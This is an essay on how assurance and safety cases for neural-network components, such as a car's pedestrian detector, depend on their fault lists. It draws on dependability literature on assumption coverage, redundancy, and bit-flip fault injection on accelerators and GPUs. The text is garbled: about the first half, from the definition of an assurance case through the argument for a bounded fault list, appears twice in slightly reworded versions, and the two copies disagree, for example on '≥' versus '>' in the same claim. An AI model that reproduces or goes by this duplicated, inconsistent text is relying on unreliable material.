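# The fault scope of assurance cases for machine-learning components

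## What an assurance case claims about faults

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices often ask for one before they let a product into service. The argument covers only the stated context, so a safety case for a vehicle on paved roads does not show that the vehicle is safe on a ploughed field.

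Some of these systems now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers who must argue for such a component often show that it maintains its performance under a list of faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, a dirty lens or a dead traffic signal. The case's fault scope is the set of fault circumstances it covers, and the argument holds only within that scope. Accidents also come from faults that nobody listed, from several faults at once, and from situations in which every part works as designed. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers studied how much an argument over a list can establish, and how much risk remains outside it, long before cars used neural networks. Most of the vocabulary and arithmetic comes from their work.

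### From a flipped bit to a missed pedestrian

Most dependability engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

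For example, a car might have a camera, a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in each frame, and a planner that brakes for the boxes. A stray particle flips one bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers set by training. The flipped bit is a fault, and it is dormant until a computation reads that weight. When the network processes the next frame, it multiplies by the corrupted weight and produces a wrong number. That number is an error, and the fault is now active. The error then produces more wrong numbers in the next layer. Often the final result is unaffected, because the change is too small or a later step discards the value. In this case, however, the network draws no box around a woman at the kerb, so the detector has failed.

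When the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, the missing box is an external fault for the planner. The planner's picture of the road then lacks the pedestrian, which is an error, and the car drives on, which is a failure of the car. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls the steps in this chain activation (a fault becomes an error), propagation (an error becomes a failure) and causation (the failure of one part becomes a fault for the next). Whether the missing box is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary. It is a failure to the engineer responsible for the detector and a fault to the engineer responsible for the planner, so readers of a fault list need to know which component's engineer it was written for.

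A failure mode is a way something can fail. The detector can stop sending frames, send its boxes too late to be useful, put a box in the wrong place, leave one out, or flicker between right and wrong answers. Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that the system signals from failures that it does not. A camera that reports its own blackout gives the planner a reason to slow down. But if the detector leaves out a box without warning, no simple check on its output can distinguish that frame from one of an empty street.

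They define failure by the system's intended purpose, which its specification may not fully capture. A detector might meet every numerical requirement in its specification and still miss people in wheelchairs because nobody included wheelchairs in the specification. On their account, the detector has failed, and the cause is a fault of omission in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

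### Where the fault list enters the argument

Many developers draw an assurance case as a tree, often in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The top of the tree is a claim. For the detector, it might be "The detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake in time." The context, drawn beside the claim, defines its terms. Here it would include what counts as a pedestrian, the number that "reliably enough" stands for, and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the developer built the system (say, city streets by day at up to 50 km/h). The next level down is a strategy, which describes how the claim breaks down into smaller ones. The bottom level is the evidence, such as test reports, analyses and records from the road.

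The fault list first appears as context: "faults considered: bit flips in weight memory, dead pixels, dirt on the lens, lost frames". The strategy, "argue over each fault considered", then yields one sub-claim per fault. The list also determines the evidence, which comes from fault injection. Engineers deliberately introduce each listed fault, flipping bits in memory or painting dirt onto recorded images, and measure how the detector performs. Knoll and co-workers at the Technische Universität München presented tests that check whether a safety-critical system handles its assumed faults correctly and on time, and offered the results as strong arguments for a safety case.

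The sub-claims and tests all derive from one list of faults, so omitting a fault from that list leaves no sub-claim unsupported and causes no test to fail. A reviewer who checks the argument branch by branch will not see the omission.

Suppose every test passes. The developer has then established a restricted claim: *for every fault on the list, performance stays above the threshold*. In symbols, let F be the list, let m(f) be the detector's measured performance with fault f present, and let θ be the threshold. The claim is

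m(f) ≥ θ for every f in F.

Read literally, this claim covers only the faults in F, taken one at a time, and each f stands for whatever the engineers actually injected under that name. Because m is a score over a test set, the detector can score well and still miss the same few people every time. To conclude that the detector is safe when things go wrong, the developer must argue separately that F contains everything that matters.

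### What the restricted claim leaves open

Few developers write out their fault scope in full. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) is an exception. It lists the assumptions behind a mathematical proof about a model of a self-driving car's computers. The proof assumes that all faults are permanent, which excludes transient faults, and that the system always detects them. It also assumes that the power supply, the on-chip networks and a secondary network for the safety channel never fail, and that the on-chip networks have infinite capacity. Several faults may occur together only in certain combinations, chosen so that the vehicle can always reach a safe state in some degraded mode.

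The stated reason was to keep the model small enough to verify while keeping it relevant, and publishing the list deserves credit. But the proof does not cover a half-second dip in the supply voltage, and the condition on combinations comes rather close to assuming what a passenger would most want proved.

The dip in voltage is an unlisted fault, and unlisted faults are the most obvious gap in any restricted claim. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes one common cause, the "Horning syndrome", in which a designer forgets that the physical environment may change and produce conditions that nobody anticipated. For example, a city might replace its street lamps with a type that flickers in step with the camera. Avižienis and colleagues treat the omission as itself a fault, since a specification can be wrong about which fault classes to tolerate. Their own catalogue shows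 how hard that choice is. They sort faults by eight two-way criteria, which would give 256 combinations if all were possible. They judged 31 likely and added that more may be found.

An assurance case can also miss a fault that it lists, if the engineers modelled the fault too narrowly. The test rig may represent "dirt on the lens" as a soft grey disc in the middle of the picture, while on the road it may be a crust of dried salt across the lower third, where the children are. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) considers a car in which electronic messages replace the hydraulic line to the brakes. A faulty computer sends a brake command that is slightly out of specification, perhaps a little late or low in voltage. The receivers at the four wheels have slightly different tolerances. All four are correct, since each accepts everything that the specification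 requires it to accept, but only the two on the left also accept the marginal command. Only the left wheels brake, and the car turns. The entry "brake computer sends an invalid message" does not cover this fault if its tests used only messages that all four wheels reject. Kopetz reports that experiments had produced asymmetric failures of this type.

Combinations of faults go untested for a different reason: there are so many of them. A list of 20 faults has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a plan that tests each fault singly covers none of them. Suppose a detector must find 90 per cent of pedestrians, and it finds 93 per cent with dirt on the lens and 92 per cent with a weak image sensor. It passes with either fault alone, but those figures don't determine how it performs with both, when it might find 91 per cent or 60. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces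 system failures to several coexisting faults. Faults are also not independent, since one storm can splash the camera, cut the power to the traffic signals and send people running across the road under umbrellas. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause like this brings down several parts together.

A detector can also miss a man carrying a mattress in front of a low sun while the camera, chip and software all work as designed. Automotive engineers call the weakness behind such an event a functional insufficiency, a limitation of the function that can cause harm without any broken part. Some would still call this a fault, namely a mistake in the specification or the training data, and they have a point under the broad definition of "fault". But this makes little difference to the fault list, because an engineer can flip a bit or smear a lens but can't reproduce an undiscovered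 gap by breaking a part.

### The case for a bounded list

A developer who writes a fault list sets the test that his own system must pass. Kopetz, who spent years designing computers for aircraft and cars that have no mechanical backup, nevertheless ranks what he calls the *fault hypothesis* as the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. It states explicitly which faults, and how many, the system must tolerate, and so divides all possible faults into covered and uncovered ones.

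His case rests partly on how rarely a critical service is allowed to fail. The target is about one failure in 10⁹ hours, or some 114,000 years, while a single component, on his figures, fails about once in 10⁶ hours. Nobody can test a whole system for long enough to confirm that it meets the target, so the safety argument has to combine the failure rates and failure modes of the parts, which engineers can measure, with a mathematical model of how the parts fit together. That model needs a statement of what a part can do when it fails, so there would be no safety argument to examine if the faults were left unbounded.

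He gives four reasons why people need the hypothesis in writing. The designer needs it because it determines how many units the system requires. Surviving k failures takes k + 1 units if a failed unit always falls silent, 2k + 1 if the units stay synchronised, and 3k + 1 if a failed unit may do anything, including sending different wrong answers to different neighbours. The certifier needs it because no test result counts as a pass or a fail until someone has stated which faults the system should survive. Engineers also need it to estimate how well the assumptions match reality, since nobody can attach a probability to an unwritten assumption. Finally, they need it to design a fallback in case the hypothesis turns out false, because the fallback has to handle the faults that the hypothesis excludes.

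In *On the Fault Hypothesis for a Safety-Critical Real-Time System*, Kopetz (2006) makes a strong case for a fault hypothesis that is more demanding than the usual list of faults. It should state which unit fails as a whole, in which modes it fails, how often it fails in each mode, how and how quickly the system detects the failure, and how long recovery takes. A list such as "bit flips, dirty camera, dead traffic signal" specifies none of this. Kopetz starts from the need for a system far more dependable than any of its components, and he divides the design work into four phases. Designers first form the hypothesis, then design an architecture that tolerates those faults, then build and validate it, and finally run experiments to confirm that the assumptions hold in reality. Much of the trouble with fault lists for learned components comes from stopping after the third phase.

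Avižienis and colleagues give a less flattering explanation for such lists. Aerospace specifications commonly state how many failures a system must tolerate and in what manner. "FO/FS", for instance, requires a system to stay operational after the first failure and to fail safely after the second. They remark that nobody would need such lists if engineers could overcome the limits of their own analysis, above all the difficulty of checking assumptions against the real world. On this view, the list substitutes for knowledge that the engineers lack. I think this account differs from Kopetz's only in emphasis, and both raise the practical question of how often the list covers what actually happens.

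## What an assurance case claims about faults

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. Regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices often ask for one before they let a product into service. The argument applies only to the stated context, so a safety case for a vehicle on paved roads does not show that the vehicle is safe on a ploughed field.

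Some of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers often argue for such a component by showing that it keeps its performance under a list of faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, a dirty lens or a dead traffic signal. The fault scope of an assurance case is the set of fault circumstances it covers, and the argument holds only inside that scope. Accidents also come from unlisted faults, from several faults at once, and from situations in which every part works as designed. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers studied how much an argument over a list can establish, and how much risk stays outside it, long before neural networks were used in cars. Most of the vocabulary and arithmetic comes from them.

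### From a flipped bit to a missed pedestrian

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

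For example, a car might have a camera, a neural network that detects pedestrians by drawing a box around each one in each frame, and a planner that brakes for the boxes. A stray particle flips one bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The flipped bit is a fault, and it stays dormant until a computation reads that weight. When the network processes the next frame, it multiplies by the corrupted weight and produces a wrong number. The fault is now active, and the wrong number is an error. The next layer uses that number and produces more wrong numbers. These may not affect the output, because the change is too small or a later step discards the value. But if they cause the network to leave out the box around a woman at the kerb, the detector has failed.

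For the planner, the missing box is an external fault. It causes an error, the absence of a pedestrian from the planner's picture of the road, and then a failure of the car, which drives on. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* names the steps in this chain: activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an error into a failure, and causation turns one part's failure into a fault for the next. The right term therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. The engineer responsible for the detector would call the missing box a failure, while the engineer responsible for the planner would call it a fault, so a reader of a fault list needs to know which component the list covers.

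A failure mode is a way something can fail. The detector can stop sending frames, send its boxes too late to be useful, put a box in the wrong place, leave one out, or flicker between right and wrong answers. Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that the system signals from those it does not. If a camera signals that it has blacked out, the planner has a reason to slow down. If the detector leaves out a box without warning, the planner cannot tell that frame from one of an empty street.

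They define failure against what the system is for, which may differ from what its specification describes. A detector might meet every numerical requirement in its specification and still miss people in wheelchairs because the specification doesn't mention them. They count this as a failure caused by a fault of omission in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

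### Where the fault list enters the argument

Many developers draw an assurance case as a tree, often in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The top of the tree is a claim, such as "The detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake in time." The context beside the claim defines its terms. In this example, it would include what counts as a pedestrian, a numerical value for "reliably enough", and the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developer built the system (say, city streets by day at up to 50 km/h). Below the claim is a strategy, a statement of how the claim breaks down into smaller ones. The evidence is at the bottom and consists of test reports, analyses, and records from the road.

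The fault list first appears as context, "faults considered: bit flips in weight memory, dead pixels, dirt on the lens, lost frames". It appears again in the strategy, "argue over each fault considered", which yields one sub-claim per fault. It also determines the evidence, which engineers gather by fault injection. They introduce each listed fault on purpose, flipping bits in memory or painting dirt onto recorded images, and measure how the detector performs. Knoll and co-workers at the Technische Universität München presented tests that check whether a safety-critical system handles its assumed faults correctly and on time, and offered the results as strong arguments for a safety case.

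Because the sub-claims and tests all derive from one list of faults, omitting a fault from that list leaves no sub-claim unsupported and causes no test to fail. A reviewer who checks the tree branch by branch will therefore find nothing wrong.

Suppose every test passes. The developer has then established a restricted claim: *for every fault on the list, performance stays above the threshold*. In symbols, let F be the list, let m(f) be the detector's measured performance with fault f present, and let θ be the threshold. The claim is

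m(f) > θ for every f in F.

Read literally, the claim covers only the faults in F, and each f stands for whatever the engineers actually injected under that name. It covers these faults only one at a time. Because m is a score over a test set, the detector can score well and still miss the same few people every time. To conclude that "the detector is safe when things go wrong", the developer must also show, with a separate argument, that F contains everything that matters.

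### What the restricted claim leaves open

The gaps are easiest to find where the fault scope is written out. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) lists the assumptions behind a mathematically verified model of a self-driving car's computer design. The model excludes transient faults and assumes that all faults are permanent and always detected. It also assumes that the power supply, the on-chip networks and the secondary network serving the safety channel never fail, and that the on-chip networks have infinite capacity. Several faults may occur together only in certain combinations, chosen so that some degraded mode always remains to bring the vehicle to a safe state.

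They said they wanted to keep the model small enough to verify but still relevant, and they deserve credit for publishing the list. But the proof does not cover a half-second dip in the supply voltage, and the condition on combinations comes fairly close to assuming what a passenger would most want proved.

The dip in voltage is an unlisted fault, the most obvious gap in any restricted claim. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes one way such a gap arises, the "Horning syndrome", in which a designer fails to consider that the physical environment may change and produce conditions that nobody anticipated. For example, a city might replace its street lamps with a type that flickers in step with the camera. Avižienis and colleagues treat the omission itself as a fault, since a specification can be wrong about which fault classes to tolerate. Their catalogue shows how hard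 that choice is. They sort faults by eight two-way criteria, which would give 256 combinations if all were possible. They judged 31 likely and added that more may be found.

An assurance case can also list a fault but fail to cover it, because the engineers modelled it too narrowly. For example, the test rig may represent "dirt on the lens" as a soft grey disc in the middle of the picture, while the dirt on the road is a crust of dried salt across the lower third. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) considers a car in which electronic messages replace the hydraulic line to the brakes. A faulty computer sends a brake command that is slightly out of specification, a little late or a little low in voltage. The receivers at the four wheels have slightly different tolerances, but all are correct, since each accepts everything that the specification requires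 it to accept. The two on the left also accept the marginal command and the two on the right reject it, so only the left wheels brake and the car turns. Kopetz notes that experiments had produced this kind of disagreement between receivers. An entry that reads "brake computer sends an invalid message" does not cover this fault if the tests behind it used only messages that all four wheels reject.

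Combinations of faults escape for a different reason, their number. A list of 20 faults has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a plan that tests each fault alone covers none of them. Suppose a detector must find 90 per cent of pedestrians, and it finds 93 per cent with dirt on the lens and 92 per cent with a weak image sensor. It passes both tests, but with both faults present it might find 91 per cent or 60. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults. Faults are also not always independent. One storm can splash the camera, cut the power to the traffic signals and send people running across the road under umbrellas. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause brings down several parts together.

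A detector can miss a person even when the camera, chip and software all work as designed, for example when a man is carrying a mattress with the low sun behind him. Automotive engineers call the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, a limitation of the function that can cause harm without any broken part. Under the broad definition of "fault", a mistake in the specification or the training data arguably counts as one. This makes little difference to the fault list, because an engineer can flip a bit or smear a lens but can't reproduce an undiscovered gap by breaking a part.

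### The case for a bounded list

Kopetz, whose architecture is meant for aircraft and cars with no mechanical backup, ranks the *fault hypothesis* as the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. In it, developers state explicitly which faults, and how many, the system must tolerate. This divides all possible faults into covered and uncovered ones.

Part of his argument is that a critical service must fail too rarely for anyone to confirm the rate by testing the whole system. His target is one failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, while a single component in his example fails about once in 10⁶ hours. The safety argument therefore has to combine the failure rates and failure modes of the parts, which engineers can measure, with a mathematical model of how the parts fit together. That model needs a statement of what a part can do when it fails, so a developer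 who refused to bound the faults would have no model for a reviewer to check.

He gives four reasons for putting the hypothesis in writing. First, the designer needs it to decide how many units to build. Surviving k failures takes k + 1 units if a failed unit always falls silent, 2k + 1 if the units stay synchronised, and 3k + 1 if a failed unit may do anything, including sending different wrong answers to different neighbours. Second, the certifier can't judge whether a test result is a pass or a fail without knowing which faults the system should survive. Third, engineers can't estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold unless someone has written them down. Fourth, engineers need the hypothesis to design a fallback in case it turns out to be false.

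In *On the Fault Hypothesis for a Safety-Critical Real-Time System*, Kopetz (2006) makes a strong case for a fault hypothesis that is more than a list of fault names. He starts from the need for a system far more dependable than any of its components. He wants the hypothesis to state which unit fails as a whole, in which modes it fails, how often it does so in each mode, how the system detects the failure and how quickly, and how long recovery takes. A list such as "bit flips, dirty camera, dead traffic signal" specifies almost none of this. Kopetz divides the work into four phases, in which designers form the hypothesis, design an architecture that tolerates those faults, build and validate it, and run experiments to confirm that the assumptions hold in reality. A developer who stops once the system has passed its fault-injection tests has skipped those experiments.

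Avižienis and colleagues give a less flattering explanation of why fault lists exist. Aerospace specifications traditionally state how many failures a system must tolerate and in what manner. "FO/FS", for instance, requires the system to stay operational after the first failure and to fail safely after the second. They remark that nobody would need such lists if engineers could overcome the limits of their own analysis, including the difficulty of checking assumptions against the real world. On this view, engineers use the list in place of knowledge they don't have. This is compatible with everything Kopetz wants from the list, but it makes it hard to avoid estimating how often actual failures stay within the list's limits.

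### How often the world stays inside the list

The name for that number is assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a lecture that draws on a paper he had published in 1992, puts it into a formula. Let X stand for everything the designers assumed. Then

P(property holds in the real system) = P(property holds, given X) × P(X) + ε.

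The term ε covers the cases in which the assumptions were false but the system, by luck, did not fail. An engineer who cannot justify relying on that luck has to set ε to zero.

A bound on the risk follows in two steps, though Powell does not print it in this form. Write c for P(X), the probability that the considered circumstances hold, and e for the risk of an unsafe outcome within those circumstances. The probability of a safe outcome is then at least (1 − e) × c. Subtract from one, and

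P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)c = ec + (1 − c) ≤ e + (1 − c).

Suppose the detector's developers have reduced e, the risk inside their fault scope, to 10⁻⁶ per trip, and that 999 trips in 1,000 stay within the circumstances they considered, so that c = 0.999. The bound is 0.000001 + 0.001, or 0.001001, and the uncovered part makes up 99.9 per cent of it. If the team works for another year and cuts e tenfold, the bound falls to 0.0010001, a change too small to detect in practice. If the team instead finds out what happens on nine tenths of the trips that leave the scope, and brings those trips inside at the same low risk, c rises to 0.9999 and the bound falls almost tenfold.

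It is an upper bound, because it counts every trip outside the scope as a disaster. Most such trips presumably end well. If only one in a hundred went wrong, the total risk would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, still eleven times the figure that the safety case supports, so the conclusion still holds. But a developer who relies on a low failure rate outside the scope also has to defend a claim about how the system behaves in circumstances that nobody has analysed.

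The weak point of the method is c. *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, by Freiling and Armknecht, reports from a seminar discussion that in safety engineering the assumptions are usually fixed for a given scenario and can often be measured, as with component failure rates and the maximum frequency of bit flips. In security, an expert sets the assumption, somebody has to keep checking whether it is still correct, and it can change overnight. The surroundings of a pedestrian detector seem to fall somewhere between the two. New street lamps, scooters and winter coat fashions do not have a rate in the same sense that bit flips do. Avižienis and colleagues hold that checking assumptions precisely against reality takes more knowledge of the technology and its use than anyone can generally achieve. The 0.999 above is an illustration, and a real safety case would struggle to defend that or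 any other number. Still, the bound establishes that a very small e cannot make up for a c that nobody has estimated.

### When a third computer makes matters worse

Powell gives an example, with no neural network in it, that shows when redundancy does not help. Each computer has a mean time to failure of five years, and a mission lasts ten hours. The chance that a given computer fails during the mission is about λt = 10/43,800, or 2.28 × 10⁻⁴, where λ is the failure rate and t is the mission time.

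The designers assume that a failed computer simply stops. Let p be the coverage of that assumption. Freiling and Armknecht, restating the definition from Powell's 1992 paper, define coverage as the probability that the assumed behaviour proves true in practice, given that the component has failed. p therefore differs from c, which describes the whole system over the whole mission. Powell plots his results as curves, so the figures below are first-order approximations calculated from his parameters, keeping only the largest terms.

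Two computers on this assumption tolerate one failure. The pair is lost if either machine fails in some way other than stopping, because its wrong output then goes out as if it were right, and it is also lost if both machines stop. The unreliability, the chance of losing the system during the mission, is about

2(1 − p)λt + (λt)².

At p = 0.99 this comes to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, about a fiftieth of the unreliability of a single computer. On the same assumption, a system with three computers can survive two of them stopping, but its unreliability is about 3(1 − p)λt + (λt)³, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 50% higher than with two.

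Designers who allow a failed computer to do anything, rather than assuming it stops, need four machines to tolerate one failure. The system fails when any two of the four fail. There are six possible pairs, so its unreliability is about 6(λt)² = 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, roughly one-fifteenth that of the two-machine system that relies on the assumption.

| Computers | Assumed failure mode | Failures tolerated | Unreliability at p = 0.99 | At p = 0.9999 | At p = 1 |
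|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | stops | 1 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | stops | 2 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | arbitrary | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The bound e + (1 − c) explains the pattern. For the pair, e is the chance that both machines stop, (λt)², and 1 − c is the chance that some machine breaks the assumption, 2(1 − p)λt. A third machine shrinks e to almost nothing, but it can also break the assumption, so 1 − c grows by half. When the assumption is weak, 1 − c is already nearly all of the risk with two machines, so shrinking e makes little difference. The third machine helps only if 1 − p is smaller than λt, which here means a p above about 0.9998.

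Real hardware may well fall short of that. Kopetz reports rough ratios, from fault-injection experiments, of components that failed silently to components that failed by sending messages at the wrong time. The ratio was about 50 to 1 without an error detector (a p of roughly 0.98) and about 1,000 to 1 with a local guardian, a device that blocks badly timed messages (roughly 0.999). These figures are only orders of magnitude and come from different machines than Powell's, but on his parameters either value of p would mean the third computer was not worth adding. With an independent central guardian, the experimenters had so far seen no failures that sent mistimed messages.

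Telephone engineers had met a version of the problem by 1973. In *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, Arnold (1973) pointed out that duplication assumes it takes two faults to put a system out of service, but that in practice some single faults do so, and even a few of them may do severe damage. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) extends the point to systems that work as long as k of their n units work. If coverage is imperfect, these systems have an optimum number of units.

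The most pessimistic assumption is not necessarily the best one. If failed computers always stopped, the simple pair would be six times more reliable than the four machines built for arbitrary failures, and by this arithmetic the pair is more reliable for any p above about 0.9994. Powell concludes that more permissive assumptions have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability". Avižienis and colleagues add that the extra units and the more complex mechanisms they need can lower overall dependability.

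The assumption that a failed unit stops looks poor for the pedestrian detector. Suppose a planner uses three detectors, ignores any that stops sending frames, and trusts the others. A network that misses a pedestrian still sends well-formed frames at the normal rate, so p, the probability that a failed detector stops, is close to zero for this kind of failure. The designers could instead have the car brake whenever any of the three reports a person. A miss by one detector would then do no harm, but the car would brake more often for people who are not there. This arrangement also assumes that the three detectors miss different people, and three copies of one network, trained on the same images and facing the same low sun, will all miss a man carrying a mattress.

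## Hardware faults in chips that run neural networks

Bit flips are among the best-measured faults that a safety case for a pedestrian detector might list, so if the case can quantify any fault, it should be able to quantify this one. Engineers can measure how often stray particles flip bits in a given memory, and they can simulate these flips in software as often as they like.

In the usual fault model (the description of the fault that engineers inject), one randomly chosen bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The bit may belong to a weight, an activation (a value that one layer of the network passes to the next) or a register (a small store inside the processor that holds a number during a calculation). Everything else on the chip works, and the flip does no lasting damage to the hardware.

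### What one flip does to a weight

The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A common format for weights is the 32-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer E, and 23 fraction bits that form an integer F. Its value, apart from a few special cases, is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2²³).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 (01111110 in binary) and F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds 2⁻²⁴ to the weight, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small for any test to detect. Flipping the second exponent bit subtracts 64 from E and leaves a weight of about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero, but a network can often work without one weight. A weight of 10³⁸ is more harmful because it makes its term far larger than all the others in the sum.

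The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it makes the weight enormous, infinite or undefined. If all 32 bits are equally likely to flip, about one flip in 32 does this.

Many chips store weights as 8-bit integers instead. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses a scheme in which the largest weight in a layer corresponds to the integer 127, and flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps. A single flip therefore can't change a weight by much more than the size of the layer's largest weight. An entry that reads "bit flips in weight memory" could refer to either of two very different faults, because it doesn't specify the number format.

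### From injected flips to a failure rate

A fault-injection campaign repeats one experiment thousands of times. Engineers run the network on an input, flip one bit during the run, and compare the output with that of a fault-free run. If the output is wrong and nothing has raised an alarm, they count a silent data corruption. If k of n flips cause silent data corruption, k/n estimates the probability that a flip does so. After 3,000 injections without a corruption, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

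This probability assumes that a flip has already happened. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) stress in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that engineers must combine such a probability with the fault rate before drawing conclusions about a whole system. They also recommend sampling both faults and workloads from those the system will meet in operation. For the pedestrian detector, that means injecting flips while it processes crowded crossings as well as empty roads.

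In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues ran an early fault-injection campaign for accelerators, chips built to run neural networks. They tested four image classifiers on a simulator modified so that each line of code corresponded to a piece of hardware. They injected 3,000 random bit flips into each latch (a one-bit store between calculation steps) and 3,000 into each type of buffer, with one flip per run. A run counted as a corruption when the network's top-ranked answer differed from its fault-free answer. In one example, the network classified a truck as a bird.

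To get a failure rate, they added up three factors over the components of the chip:

failure rate = Σ (raw flip rate per megabit) × (size in megabits) × (probability of silent corruption).

Failure rates are measured in FIT. One FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours, which is Kopetz's target for a critical service. Li and colleagues estimated a raw bit-flip rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit by extrapolating from measurements on an older manufacturing process. The accelerator's main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, which gives about 125 flips per 10⁹ hours. When the chip runs AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 categories, a flip in that buffer has a 0.16 per cent chance of changing the answer, so the buffer contributes 0.20 FIT. For ConvNet, a small network with ten categories, the chance is 69.70 per cent and the contribution is 87 FIT. Li and colleagues' budget for the entire automotive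 chip, of which the accelerator is a small part, was 10 FIT.

They also found, consistent with the arithmetic for a weight of 0.5, that only flips in the high-order exponent bits of floating-point numbers were likely to change an answer, and that a change from 0 to 1 did more harm than one from 1 to 0. In AlexNet, a flip in a latch changed the answer 7.19 per cent of the time with a 32-bit fixed-point format that had a very wide range of values. With another 32-bit format that had a narrower range, the probability was 240 times lower. Later steps in AlexNet also erased most errors, because they set negative values to zero or kept only the largest of several neighbours. On average, about 84 per cent of the flips had no remaining effect by the last layer.

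Based on these results, Li and colleagues proposed checking each layer's values against the range seen in fault-free runs, widened by 10 per cent. The check caught roughly 92 per cent of the harmful bit flips in the networks and number formats where they tried it.

The absolute rates are less reliable. For AlexNet, Li and colleagues give 3.00 FIT for the small filter memories beside the processing units. Their table lists 1,344 of these memories at 3.52 kilobytes each, which gives about 24 FIT at a corruption probability of 3.17 per cent. Confusing megabytes with megabits would explain the factor of eight, and correcting the error would put the accelerator well over the budget instead of within it.

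The formula also sums only over the components in the fault model, so any component left out counts as zero. Li and colleagues left out the control logic, the combinational logic (circuits that calculate but store nothing), the host processor, the main memory and the data buses, because combinational logic is much less sensitive to particles than storage and the host does most of the scheduling.

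### Checking the injector against a neutron beam

A neutron beam hits the whole chip, including the control logic. Engineers place a working chip in the beam, run a program on it and count the errors. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, a 2020 study of a graphics processor, used beams between four and seven orders of magnitude more intense than the natural neutron flux at sea level, which allows engineers to scale the results back to ordinary conditions. However, experimenters who see a wrong output cannot tell which part of the chip caused it.

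In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) used beam tests to check whether fault injection gives realistic failure rates for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run many neural networks. They tested 15 programs, including two versions of the object detector YOLO, on two generations of NVIDIA hardware. The 1,224 hours in the beam corresponded to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. They also injected over 50,000 bit flips per generation with two software tools, SASSIFI and NVBitFI.

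The prediction for a program is a sum over the types of instruction and memory it uses. For each type, the amount used is multiplied by the failure rate of that unit and by the probability that a fault there reaches the output. The sum is then adjusted for how much of the GPU the program keeps busy at once. Because the failure rates came from beam tests of small purpose-built programs, the comparison favours fault injection more than a test of software injection alone would have.

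The table gives their average ratios of the beam rate to the predicted rate. "ECC" stands for error-correcting code, extra stored bits that let the memory correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

| GPU | ECC | Silent errors, beam ÷ prediction | Crashes, beam ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40c | off | 0.5 (SASSIFI), 1.8 (NVBitFI) | 120 |
| K40c | on | 7.9 (SASSIFI), 2.7 (NVBitFI) | 629 |
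| V100 | off | −2.2 | 60 |
| V100 | on | 10.2 | 46,700 |

The predictions for silent errors were reasonable. Most were within a factor of five of the beam result, though 25 of the 38 were too low. A minus sign marks overestimates, which partly cancel underestimates in the averages. Predictions for some programs were further off. The beam rate for YOLOv2 on the K40c without ECC was 12 times the prediction, while the prediction for YOLOv3 was too high by a factor of seven.

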